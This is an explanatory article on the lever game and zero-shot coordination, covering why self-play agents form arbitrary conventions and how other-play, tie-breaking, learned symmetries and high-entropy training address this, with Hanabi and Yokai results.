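# The Lever Game: Arbitrary Conventions and Coordination with Unfamiliar Partners

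## The lever game and why self-play fails it

The lever game is a puzzle about cooperating with a stranger. Two players face the same ten levers and each pulls one, without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn the amount it pays; otherwise, they earn nothing. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used the game to show that artificial agents trained to cooperate in the usual way can work perfectly with the partner they practised with and fail with anybody else.

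The puzzle has two versions. In the first, all ten levers are worth 1 point. The levers have no labels, meaning names, numbers or positions that both players could use to tell them apart, so neither player can guess that the other will choose "the leftmost one" or "number seven". Whichever lever one player pulls, the other has a one in ten chance of pulling the same one. The expected reward is therefore 0.1, and no strategy can improve on it.

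In the second version, nine levers still give a reward of 1, but the tenth gives only 0.9. The tenth is now the only lever that both players can single out, and if both pull it, they earn 0.9 every time. A player who looked only at the rewards would ignore it. If both players do this and choose at random among the other nine, they match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11.

Hedging between the two plans doesn't help much. Suppose each player pulls the odd lever with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random among the nine. The expected reward is

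0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9

where the first term covers the case in which both pull the odd lever, and the second the case in which both stay among the nine and happen to match. At *p* = 0 this gives 0.11 and at *p* = 1 it gives 0.9, but at *p* = 0.5 it gives only about 0.25. The formula also shows that the exact size of the discount hardly matters. If the odd lever paid 0.12 instead of 0.9, pulling it would still be the best plan for two players who follow the same rule, because 0.12 is more than 1/9.

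The odd lever can be the better choice even when the stranger is unlikely to pull it. If the stranger pulls it with probability *q* and otherwise chooses uniformly at random among the other nine, the expected reward is 0.9*q* for the odd lever and (1 − *q*)/9 for any other lever. The odd lever is therefore better when *q* exceeds about 11%.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) includes a version of the game with four colours instead of levers, in which red has a lower payoff than yellow, blue or green. Red is still the natural choice, since the players have no way to agree on one of the other three.

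### Practising with a copy

Most agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions given what the agent has seen so far. In the lever game, a policy is ten probabilities, one for each lever.

An agent learning a two-player game needs a partner to practise with, and the easiest one to get is a copy of itself. In self-play, one learner controls all the players and improves their joint score or, in a competitive game, improves each side against the other. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that self-play remains one of the most common ways to train agents that interact. It has produced superhuman players of chess, go and poker.

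Those are all zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Suppose two separate training runs on a two-player zero-sum game each find an optimal pair of policies. Player one's policy from the first run guarantees at least some amount *v* against any opponent, and player two's policy from the second run concedes at most *v* to any opponent. If these two policies meet, player one therefore gets exactly *v*, the same as in either run. The optimal policies are interchangeable, so according to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), it does no harm in these games that self-play produces policies highly adapted to each other.

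Cooperative games have no such guarantee. In the second version of the lever game, self-play has nine perfect solutions, one for each lever that pays 1. A player from one solution paired with a player from another earns zero, even though each plays correctly by the standard of its own training run. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that must avoid each other by swerving left or right. Two robots from the same training run have settled on a side and pass safely, but robots from different runs crash half the time.

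The robots have learned a convention. As *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's definition, a convention is a regularity that sustains itself and settles a coordination problem among several alternatives. "Always swerve left" is also an *arbitrary* convention, because it works only if both partners adopt it and an equally good alternative could replace it. Driving on the right is arbitrary in the same way. Such a convention is fine as long as everyone on the road shares it.

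Hu and colleagues ran the experiment on the lever game itself. The game is small enough for the learner to compute exactly which change to its probabilities would raise the expected reward fastest, and then make that change. They repeated the training with 30 seeds, each producing a different stream of random numbers.

In outline, a self-play run starts with the players happening to favour one lever, say the fourth, very slightly. That makes the fourth lever slightly more likely to produce a reward, so the learner raises both players' probability of pulling it, which makes a reward from it more likely still. This repeats until both players always pull the fourth lever. In another run, the same process ends on the eighth.

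The self-play agents reached the maximum reward of 1.0 during training, but they failed entirely to coordinate when paired with agents from other runs. If the runs spread evenly over the nine levers, about one pairing in nine would match by luck, which is no better than two untrained players picking blindly among those nine.

Self-play that works as intended will not settle on the 0.9 lever. A learner that controls both players can always gain 0.1 by moving them together from that lever to one that pays 1. Hu and colleagues point out that the 0.9 lever is therefore the one choice that methods for maximising a team's score through self-play would never make. Two players on that lever are in equilibrium, since neither gains by moving alone, so a poor search might get stuck there. Researchers treat that as a defect, and a large literature looks for ways to move self-play from low-paying equilibria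 to higher-paying ones. Better optimisation of the team's score therefore makes agents less likely to choose the lever that would work with a stranger.

The failure also doesn't show up within a training run, where the score is perfect. To detect it, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Researchers train the same method several times, have every agent play every other, and put the scores in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. A large gap between the two averages means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. For agents trained by self-play in the lever game, with runs spread evenly over the nine levers, the gap would be 1 minus 1/9, or about 0.89.

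### What should the designers agree on?

The designers of the two agents could easily cheat at the lever game by agreeing beforehand on the fourth lever. To do so, they would need to know in advance which game their agents will play and have a shared way of identifying which lever is fourth.

Hu and colleagues rule this out by asking what learning rule independent designers should agree on when their agents will have to interact in situations nobody can list beforehand. The designers can agree only on a general training method, not on what each agent should do. In this problem, called zero-shot coordination, an agent must cooperate with a partner it has never met, with no chance to adapt. An example is autonomous cars from several firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day. Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which trains each agent with a partner whose lever labels are randomly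 shuffled.

Treutlein and colleagues read the set-up as a stand-in for what two people do in an unfamiliar situation. The people think separately, which corresponds to the separate training runs, but they approach such problems in a similar general way, which corresponds to the shared learning rule. As a description of firms, the set-up may seem artificial, since firms that can agree on a learning rule could presumably agree on other things too.

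The ban on shared labels takes some care to enforce with language models, which can only name a lever if it has a number. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has them play several rounds with levers that all give the same reward. If the players shared a numbering, they could all settle on lever 1. Each player therefore gets its own random numbering, which stays fixed from round to round, so one player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 8.

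*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment similar to the car example. It used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. One had extra training on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other had extra training on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The result shows that two agents that want the same outcome can fail to coordinate most of the time, even when each follows a sensible rule. But the experimenters created the conflict on purpose, so the result doesn't indicate how often real systems would hold conflicting conventions.

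Cross-play between seeds only roughly approximates play between agents from independent firms, because all the agents come from the same program. Ideally, several teams would each write the method from scratch, but that takes a lot of work. As a compromise, Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents in Yokai, a recent test environment for zero-shot coordination, while varying details of the code such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule. Agents from the same version of the code averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result supports using cross-play between seeds, though it covers only one method in one environment, and a single team chose all the variations. They also discarded half of their 22 versions because those agents scored too poorly even in self-play.

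### Partners who were not expecting company

Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem related to zero-shot coordination. In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged the field to build an agent that could work well with teammates it had never met. They compared the task to pick-up soccer, in which a good player joins a group of strangers, assesses them and finds a useful position. To compare two candidate agents, they proposed drawing a competent team from a pool, replacing one random member with each candidate in turn, and repeating this over many teams and tasks. The candidate with the higher total score is the better teammate. The new agent cannot change its teammates, which may run old software or software written by someone else.

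The two problems have different solutions in the lever game, even with the same levers and payoffs, because the best choice depends on how the partner came to be the way it is. Suppose an agent has to join a partner drawn from a population of self-play agents, spread evenly over the nine levers that pay 1. None of these partners ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so pulling it earns nothing, while any of the other nine earns 1/9 on average. The best ad hoc teammate therefore pulls a 1.0 lever, and Treutlein and colleagues describe it as randomising evenly among them. If the designers of both agents instead expected them to meet strangers, both agents should pull the 0.9 lever, which earns them about eight times as much.

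Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot coordination is a kind of ad hoc teamwork. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: no coordination beforehand, no control over the teammates, and a common objective. They count zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent receives identical rewards. Hu and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, because a zero-shot agent has no time to learn about its partner and needs to do well only with partners that are also optimised for playing with strangers. The lever game supports treating the two separately, because rewards are identical in both of the cases above and so can't explain the difference between them.

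The problem also changes when players can learn about their partner during play, which the single-round game does not allow. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) has a version with ten equal levers and two rounds, in which each player sees the partner's first pull before making its second. An agent trained with five partners, each of which always pulled its own favourite lever, averaged 1.2 points with them, 0.2 from chance matches in the first round and 1 from copying the partner in the second. Its average fell to 0.6 with partners covering all ten levers, because it had never learned to copy a partner that pulled one of the other five.

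### A place in cooperative AI

This work belongs to a wider research programme on cooperation among machines and people, which Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They described its purpose as helping individuals, human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, and complained that machine learning had concentrated on games of pure conflict, which are rare in life and leave nothing to cooperate about. The lever game is the opposite case, because the players' interests coincide completely and there is no one to distrust. Dafoe and colleagues cited the work of Hu and colleagues among approaches to building common ground between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a more recent survey, calls failures between agents with the same goals the simplest kind and says they should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating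 and at reasoning about one another. It still lists zero-shot coordination as a problem to solve where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources. The broader question of how agents should choose among several workable solutions also remains on the research agenda. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who worked with Treutlein on the 2021 paper, addressed this question in one of the school's two talks on research priorities.

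## Other-play: training against a relabelled partner

In other-play, the agent still practises with a copy of itself, but the copy's levers are relabelled, so a habit such as "always pull the fourth lever" no longer guarantees a match. The relabelling must leave the payoffs unchanged, or the two players would be practising a different game, so other-play needs an exact rule for which relabellings to allow.

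### Symmetries

A renaming of the levers is a symmetry if every pair of pulls earns the same reward before and after it. Suppose the third and seventh levers, which both pay 1, swap names. Two players who both pulled the third lever now both pull the seventh and still earn 1, and two players who pulled different levers still do. Swapping the third lever with the one that pays 0.9 is not a symmetry, because a match that paid 1 would now pay 0.9. The symmetries of the lever game are therefore the 9!, or 362,880, ways of shuffling the nine equal levers while the 0.9 lever stays put, including the one that moves nothing.

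Most games also have a situation that changes over time and that each player sees only in part. Researchers model a cooperative game of this kind as a Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions and observations, together with the probabilities that link them and a reward that all players share. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry φ as a one-to-one relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. For the way the situation develops, this means

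P(φ(*s*′) | φ(*s*), φ(*a*)) = P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

where the right-hand side is the probability that the players' actions *a* in state *s* lead to state *s*′. Matching conditions apply to the rewards and to what each player observes. Their example is a robot on a grid with its goal in the centre of the room. Turning the map upside down changes nothing, provided that "up" and "down" also trade places among the robot's actions.

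A symmetry φ also turns a policy π into a relabelled policy φ(π), which takes action φ(*a*) after the relabelled history with the same probability that π takes *a* after the original history. Under the swap above, "always pull the third lever" becomes "always pull the seventh".

### The two objectives

Self-play looks for the pair of policies that earns the most together:

max over π of J(π₁, π₂)

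Here π₁ and π₂ are the policies of the two players, π is the pair, and J is the expected total reward when they play each other. Other-play changes one term:

max over π of E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

Φ is the set of all the game's symmetries, and E is the equally weighted average over them. The first player must now do well on average across all relabelled versions of the second.

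A pair of policies that always pulls the fourth lever scores 1 in self-play. In other-play, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers that pay 1, so the expected score drops to 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a pair that always pulls it scores 0.9 under both objectives.

The earlier formula for hedging, 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9, also gives the other-play score when both players pull the odd lever with probability *p*, however they divide their remaining pulls among the other nine levers. Favouring one of those nine gains nothing, because relabelling spreads the partner's pulls evenly over them. The graph of the score against *p* bends upwards everywhere, so the score is highest at one end, in this case *p* = 1. It is lowest, about 0.099, at *p* = 1/9.1, or roughly 0.11.

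The same reasoning covers other payoffs. One odd lever worth *x* beats *m* equal levers worth 1 whenever *x* is greater than 1/*m*. More generally, other-play groups the levers that symmetries can swap, divides each group's payoff by its number of levers, and picks the group with the highest result. With one lever at 1 and nine at 0.9, the best choice is the single lever, which self-play would also find. With two levers at 0.9 and eight at 1, the pair yields 0.9/2 = 0.45 and the eight yield 1/8 = 0.125, so two strangers do best by choosing at random between the two 0.9 levers and matching half the time.

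The same reasoning applies to games with hidden information. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) work through a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal "on" or "off" without a penalty, or lose 3 points to let Bob see the animal. Either player can also quit for a reward of 1. Self-play finds two perfect conventions, "on means cat" and "on means dog". Swapping the animals is a symmetry that turns one convention into the other, so under other-play each convention scores 10 half the time and −10 the other half, averaging 0. Revealing the animal earns 7 however the animals are labelled, and is the best policy under other-play.

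### Will training find the odd lever?

Training can fail to reach the best policy. A natural starting point in the lever game is to pull all ten levers equally often, which puts *p* at 0.1. The curve is lowest at *p* = 0.11, just above this starting point, so the score rises as *p* falls. Gradient ascent, the step-by-step improvement behind the self-play runs, will therefore move the players away from the odd lever until *p* is 0 and the score is 0.111.

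A partner who pulls every lever equally often will match any choice one time in ten, so a lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 and the odd lever only 0.09. With one odd lever paying *x* and *m* levers paying 1, the expected payoff is lowest when the learner pulls the odd lever with probability 1/(*mx* + 1). An even start gives the odd lever probability 1/(*m* + 1), which is below that point whenever *x* is less than 1, so learning moves away from the odd lever. At *x* = 0.9 the even start is only slightly too low, but at *x* = 0.12 the learner would have to start by pulling the odd lever more than about 48% of the time.

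| Levers | Best policy under other-play | Where gradient ascent leads from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, nine at 1 | The single lever, scoring 0.9 | The nine, scoring 0.111 |
| One at 1, nine at 0.9 | The single lever, scoring 1 | The single lever, scoring 1 |
| Two at 0.9, eight at 1 | The pair, scoring 0.45 | The eight, scoring 0.125 |

Players who arrive at 0.111 are stuck there. If one of them tries the odd lever while the other keeps choosing among the nine, they never match. This is an instance of the general result in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) that when all players follow the same policy and no small change to that shared policy would help, no player can gain by deviating alone. The paper's experiments used a standard remedy of running two optimisation methods from ten random starting points each and keeping the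 best result. That should work well in the lever game, since random starts would fall on both sides of 11%.

Hu and colleagues report that their other-play agents settled on the odd lever, earning 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs. The paper doesn't state the starting policy. By the calculation above, either the runs began with enough weight on the odd lever, or something in the procedure, such as sampling a few relabellings at a time, moved the policy past the low point.

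K-level reasoning, which Hu and colleagues also tried, produces another arbitrary convention in the lever game. It trains a first agent to respond to a random player, a second to respond to the first, and so on. The first agent would pick one of the levers that pay 1, and its successors would pick the same one. A more recent method adds a large bonus for randomness during training. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, whatever its starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The method needs no list of symmetries. But in a game with two options paying 3 and one paying 2, both players end up choosing at random between the first two, for an average of 1.5, although the third would earn them 2 every time. This happens because the bonus keeps each player close to random during training, and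 the best response to a nearly random partner is the option with the highest payoff.

### Why the designers should agree on it

Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is the best method two designers could agree on. They assume that the designers share no labels, so one designer's "fourth lever" could be any of the nine to the other. Whatever method a designer uses, the partner therefore in effect faces an even mixture of all the relabelled versions of the resulting policy. The designers can choose the policy but not which version of it the partner faces.

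The other-play score of a pair of policies equals what two such mixtures earn together. Relabelling both players with the same symmetry does not change the score, because the players still match or miss as before, and applying one random symmetry after another gives a random symmetry. Relabelling only the partner, as other-play does, is therefore equivalent to relabelling each player independently, which is how Treutlein and colleagues write the objective.

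The policies with the highest other-play score must then form the best pair of mixtures available. If one designer switches to another method, the result is still a pair of mixtures, so it cannot score higher. Since the two agents share every reward, neither designer has a reason to switch. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium, an equilibrium between learning methods rather than moves, and conclude that it is the best one possible. Their proof relies on the unstated assumption that only one policy attains the highest score, which Treutlein and colleagues showed is not always true.

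### Shuffling in every episode

During training, each agent gets its own randomly chosen relabelling at the start of each episode (one complete play of the game), and it sees the game and acts through that relabelling until the episode ends. An agent's "lever 4" might be the real lever 7 in one episode and the real lever 2 in the next. Because the relabellings are drawn at random, the designer doesn't need to average over hundreds of thousands of symmetries. The learning algorithm stays the same, so other-play can be added to almost any self-play method.

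The two agents must get different relabellings. If both saw the levers shuffled in the same way, "lever 4" would still mean the same thing to both, and they could still rely on the convention. This requirement distinguishes other-play from ordinary domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the training conditions so that a system won't depend on them, for example by showing an object from many camera angles. Researchers still use this method, as in a card game from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where two agents must pick the same one of five cards but see the colours and positions in different arrangements. The agents have seven steps to point at cards before they choose, so they have to reach agreement during the episode.

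The designer must know the symmetries in advance, which Forkel and colleagues call the method's big drawback. The symmetries are obvious in the lever game. Algorithms can learn those of larger games, but they find only approximate ones and may miss some.

### Hanabi

The main test in the 2020 paper was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The team builds a stack in each of five colours, playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

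Agents trained by self-play can turn hints into private codes. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play can shuffle them in any of 120 ways, but it can't shuffle the numbers because the order of play depends on them. A code tied to one colour then stops working, because the partner may see that colour as any of the five.

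Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, then the strongest learning method for the game. They also tested a version with an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard. For each method they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

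| Method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered scores in self-play and greatly raised them with unfamiliar partners. The auxiliary task alone raised scores with unfamiliar partners slightly more, even though it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it pushes agents to act on what they know about their cards. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task brought a further gain, but part of it came from avoiding one bad agent. Without the worst of the 12 agents in each group, the scores were 21.09 with the auxiliary task alone and 22.49 with both.

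Relabelling colours can't remove every private code. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code is arbitrary, but it is the same for every colour, so relabelling the colours doesn't change it.

The 2020 scores are no longer the best. Forkel and colleagues reached 24.45 in two-player cross-play using a standard learning algorithm with a larger bonus for randomness than usual. The same algorithm scored 15.45 with a small bonus. Hanabi evidently doesn't have the problem that their game with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2 has.

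### Twenty people from a board game club

The theory assumes a partner trained by the same method, which people are not. To test whether other-play still helps with human partners, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. Because some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

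People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two, which would be very unlikely if the bots were equally good (*p* = 0.004).

This is good evidence that one bot was a better partner than the other, but weaker evidence about why. The experiment tested only one bot of each kind, and other-play was probably not the only difference between them. Hu and colleagues downloaded an existing self-play bot but trained the other-play bot themselves, using the auxiliary task and hardware that generated data twice as fast. Players kept their points when they ran out of lives, which the researchers thought fairer for a first meeting with a stranger. For comparison, an earlier bot hand-coded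 to play well with people had averaged about 15.

Hu and colleagues treat a high cross-play score as necessary for playing well with strangers. The self-play bot's results suggest that it is far from sufficient, since the bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed but 9.15 with people.

### Separately written versions

The optimality argument requires only that the designers agree on a method, so other-play should also work between agents with different code. By 2026 Hanabi was a poor place to test this, because cross-play scores were so close to perfect that the game could hardly measure further progress, as Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*. They built a test around the game Yokai, in which players peek at hidden cards and move them into groups by colour.

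In this game, Wolski and colleagues found that pairs from the same version of the code scored almost the same as pairs from different versions. They trained eight seeds of each version, 176 agents in all, and kept the 11 versions that averaged at least 5 points in self-play. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.61 to 5.17 within versions and 4.75 to 4.94 across them, so the researchers could have missed a gap of a few tenths of a point. They needed that many seeds because cross-play scores clustered around several values. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents, so a test with only two or three seeds could have made that version look much better or worse than it was.

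## Where the optimality argument fails

The argument that other-play is the best method two designers could agree on depends on four assumptions: that a single policy has the highest score, that the designers know the game's symmetries, that every arbitrary convention breaks one of those symmetries, and that both agents know they face the same game. Each assumption fails in some games, and the fixes researchers have proposed work only some of the time.

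### When two policies tie

Treutlein and colleagues found a tie in a game barely larger than the original. Their two-stage lever game has two levers and two rounds. Each round, a match scores 1 and a miss scores −1, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round the players can only pick at random, so they match half the time and earn 0 on average. After a miss, they would miss again if both stayed or both switched, so they may as well pick at random again. After a match, they can guarantee a second one by both repeating the same lever or both switching to the other. Since the first match happens half the time, each of these plans is worth 0.5 in total.

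Other-play gives no basis for choosing between the two plans, because it shuffles the levers only once per episode, and repeating a lever is still repeating it however the levers are labeled. If a repeater from one training run meets a switcher from another, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. If the runs split evenly between the plans, the average over all pairings is 0, the same as pulling levers at random in both rounds.

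Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on this game with other-play, and the policies learned both plans equally often. They suggest that ties may also explain why agents trained with plain other-play scored more than 8 points lower in Hanabi when paired with partners from other runs, though they didn't test this.

Their repair is tie-breaking. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them all with the same function, and keeps the one with the highest score. The function is a neural network with random weights, which both designers generate from the same seed. Like a hash function, it turns the record of an episode into a number with no meaning of its own. So that lever names don't affect the score, the method first rewrites each record so the first lever to appear becomes 0 and the next new one becomes 1. A matched episode then reads 0, 0, 0, 0 for repeaters and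 0, 0, 1, 1 for switchers. Both designers keep whichever type of policy the network happens to score higher. With 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the best possible.

Treutlein and colleagues also proved that this method is optimal when designers share no labels. No method lets such designers score more together than the highest other-play score. Two designers who break ties in the same way reach that score, because their policies differ only in the names, and neither can then gain by changing methods.

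After proving this, they argue against using it, because a random network is as arbitrary as "always pull the fourth lever", and designers who agree on a seed have made the kind of agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. They would prefer a rule that people might arrive at independently, such as repeating whatever worked.

Some games have no such rule. In the asymmetric lever game of Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an extra task in a third round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. After a miss in the first round, they are certain to match next time if, say, player one stays and player two moves. Other-play learns a rule of this kind, but the opposite rule works equally well. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to pick at random after a miss, even though no optimal method in the label-free problem would do so. Players who pick at random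 earn the same on average as they would if designers were split evenly between the two rules, and the designers don't have to agree on who moves.

They therefore propose a different problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but no seeds, parameters or code, and each writes the program independently. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague and that they can't yet define it mathematically. The test by Wolski and colleagues with 11 versions of the code comes close to this problem, except that one team wrote all the versions.

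### The same tie in economics

Economists had studied this difficulty three decades earlier. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) analyzes repeated games between players who have identical preferences but can't be sure how a partner will choose among equally good outcomes. The players use an early match as a precedent, which becomes a focal point, an option that people pick without communicating because it stands out to all of them. In some examples, players start with worse options in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

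With two options and no shared names for them, the players choose at random until they match. After that, according to Crawford and Haller, they can keep matching either by repeating their actions or by alternating between the two options. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, objected that choosing between these two rules is itself a coordination problem. If one player expects repetition and the other expects alternation, both are being reasonable, but they will fail to match. A precedent helps only players who already share a convention for continuing it. A longer run of matches doesn't remove the problem, because any finite run fits many rules that prescribe different actions for the next round.

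Coordinating is easier with three options than with two. After a miss, each player rules out both of the options just used, which leaves one. After a match, repeating is the only safe choice, because the players can't tell the other two options apart. Goyal and Janssen accept that rational players can work out what to do on their own in this case, but ties occur with two, four, or six or more options. If a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0, the expected total for two rounds with three options is 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33. With two options it is at most 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25, and the players reach that only if they agree on how to continue after a match.

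Bhaskar (1997) showed in *Breaking the Symmetry* that a small conflict of interest can also break the tie. Suppose a phone call gets cut off twice, and each time exactly one person must ring back to reconnect. If they reconnect, the person who waited gets 2 and the caller gets 1. Otherwise both get nothing. If they keep the same roles after a success, each person has a strong reason to hold out for the better role, and by Bhaskar's formulas they connect in the first round only about 41% of the time. If they swap roles after a success, both end up with 3 whoever rings first, so they have nothing to fight over and connect in the first round half the time. Swapping is therefore strictly better, which is the opposite of "repeat whatever worked". The lever game has no conflict of interest, so its tie can't be broken this way.

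Blume and Gneezy (2000) tested people on repeated coordination games of this kind in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*. They found evidence of optimal learning when the task was simple and players received limited information. But people didn't always find the optimal strategy, even when there was only one. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks made it harder to find. So proving that a unique best plan exists is a poor way to predict whether a human partner will follow it.

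### When nobody has a list of symmetries

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* shows that, for a game written out as a full table of payoffs, finding the symmetries that other-play needs is as hard as the graph automorphism problem, which is to find the ways to relabel the points of a network without changing its connections. Some restrictions make the task easier, such as allowing only the players to swap places. A game like Hanabi has too many possible situations for anyone to even write out the table.

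Designers can also miss symmetries that look obvious afterwards. In OvercookedV2, a cooperative cooking game, one agent sees the recipe and the other has to infer it. Earlier researchers applied other-play by swapping the two ingredients and reported a cross-play score of 47. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) reports 116.8 with the same swap and each agent's view centred on itself. With the original view, agents had also formed conventions around fixed positions in the kitchen, which swapping ingredients did not prevent.

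Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, learn the symmetries instead, and they loosen the definition of a symmetry. A relabelling may change the game, as long as it turns the best self-play policies into equally good ones. Suppose that matching on one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and matching on another gives the same reward later. Swapping the two actions changes the game, so ordinary other-play wouldn't consider the swap. But two teams could easily settle on different actions, and the looser definition covers this case.

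To find such relabellings, each designer trains a set of self-play policies, searches for relabellings that preserve their scores, and then runs other-play with the best ones. In Hanabi, agents that used 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that used all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for agents without other-play. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 throughout. The method worked much less well in OvercookedV2, where average cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but self-play fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between self-play and cross-play therefore narrowed mostly because agents played worse with their own training partners. The method also fails in the two-stage lever game, as Muglich and colleagues acknowledge, because no relabelling of levers turns repeating into switching.

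High-entropy training gives agents a large bonus for randomness instead of using a list of symmetries. After training, Forkel and colleagues make each agent always take its most probable action, which recovers much of the score lost to randomness. They also raised the three-player cross-play score in Hanabi from 3.57 to 24.28 by increasing the bonus. Since they used a standard learning algorithm, some of the earlier failures in Hanabi may have come from poorly chosen settings.

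The theorem behind the method is narrower than it first appeared. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in their proof, and the corrected version guarantees a single final policy only if training follows the exact gradient, without the noise of ordinary training. They also give examples where that policy is bad. Suppose that, in their cat-and-dog game, the penalty for revealing the animal is 8 points instead of 3. Revealing it still earns a net 2 points, compared with 1 for quitting. But a bonus large enough to make all runs agree also makes Bob's guesses unreliable, so Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that agents could no longer learn the game effectively.

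In the two-stage lever game, if the partner pulls levers at random, neither lever is better than the other, and the bonus also rewards random play. Random play is therefore a resting point for training, and by the theorem it is the only one when the bonus is large enough. All runs then end in random play, which earns 0, even though another policy would earn 0.5.

Even a complete list of symmetries can leave agents with no way to coordinate on one option. In the five-card game described earlier, other-play removes habits such as "always pick green", but all five cards remain equally good, so agents match no more often than chance. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* helps agents coordinate during the episode by giving each one a map of where its partner's neural network is focusing in the image. Training rewards each agent for focusing on the object that its partner will focus on next. With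 this method, agents from different training runs picked the same card 82% of the time. In OvercookedV2, the method scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 116.8 for other-play, although the margins of error are wide.

The method still requires knowing the symmetries, because it runs on top of other-play and does no better than chance in the card game without other-play. It also needs a detector for relevant objects during training, and partners that reveal where they are focusing. Revealing focus amounts to a communication channel, which the lever game doesn't allow.

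### Codes that survive relabelling

The Hanabi agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card" had a different fault. Relabelling the colours doesn't change this convention, but a partner from another training run has no way to guess it. A rule that pointed to the fourth card might have worked as well, but no permutation of colours turns one rule into the other.

Off-belief learning removes such codes by changing what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions. During training, the agent interprets those actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them. At the first level, the base policy acts at random. If only Bob's second card is red and Alice hints red, Bob learns that this card is red and his others are not. He can't conclude that Alice wants him to play his fifth card, because he interprets her hint as if she had chosen it at random. Training scores him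 in imagined situations drawn from the same belief, so following the secret code brings no reward and the code never develops.

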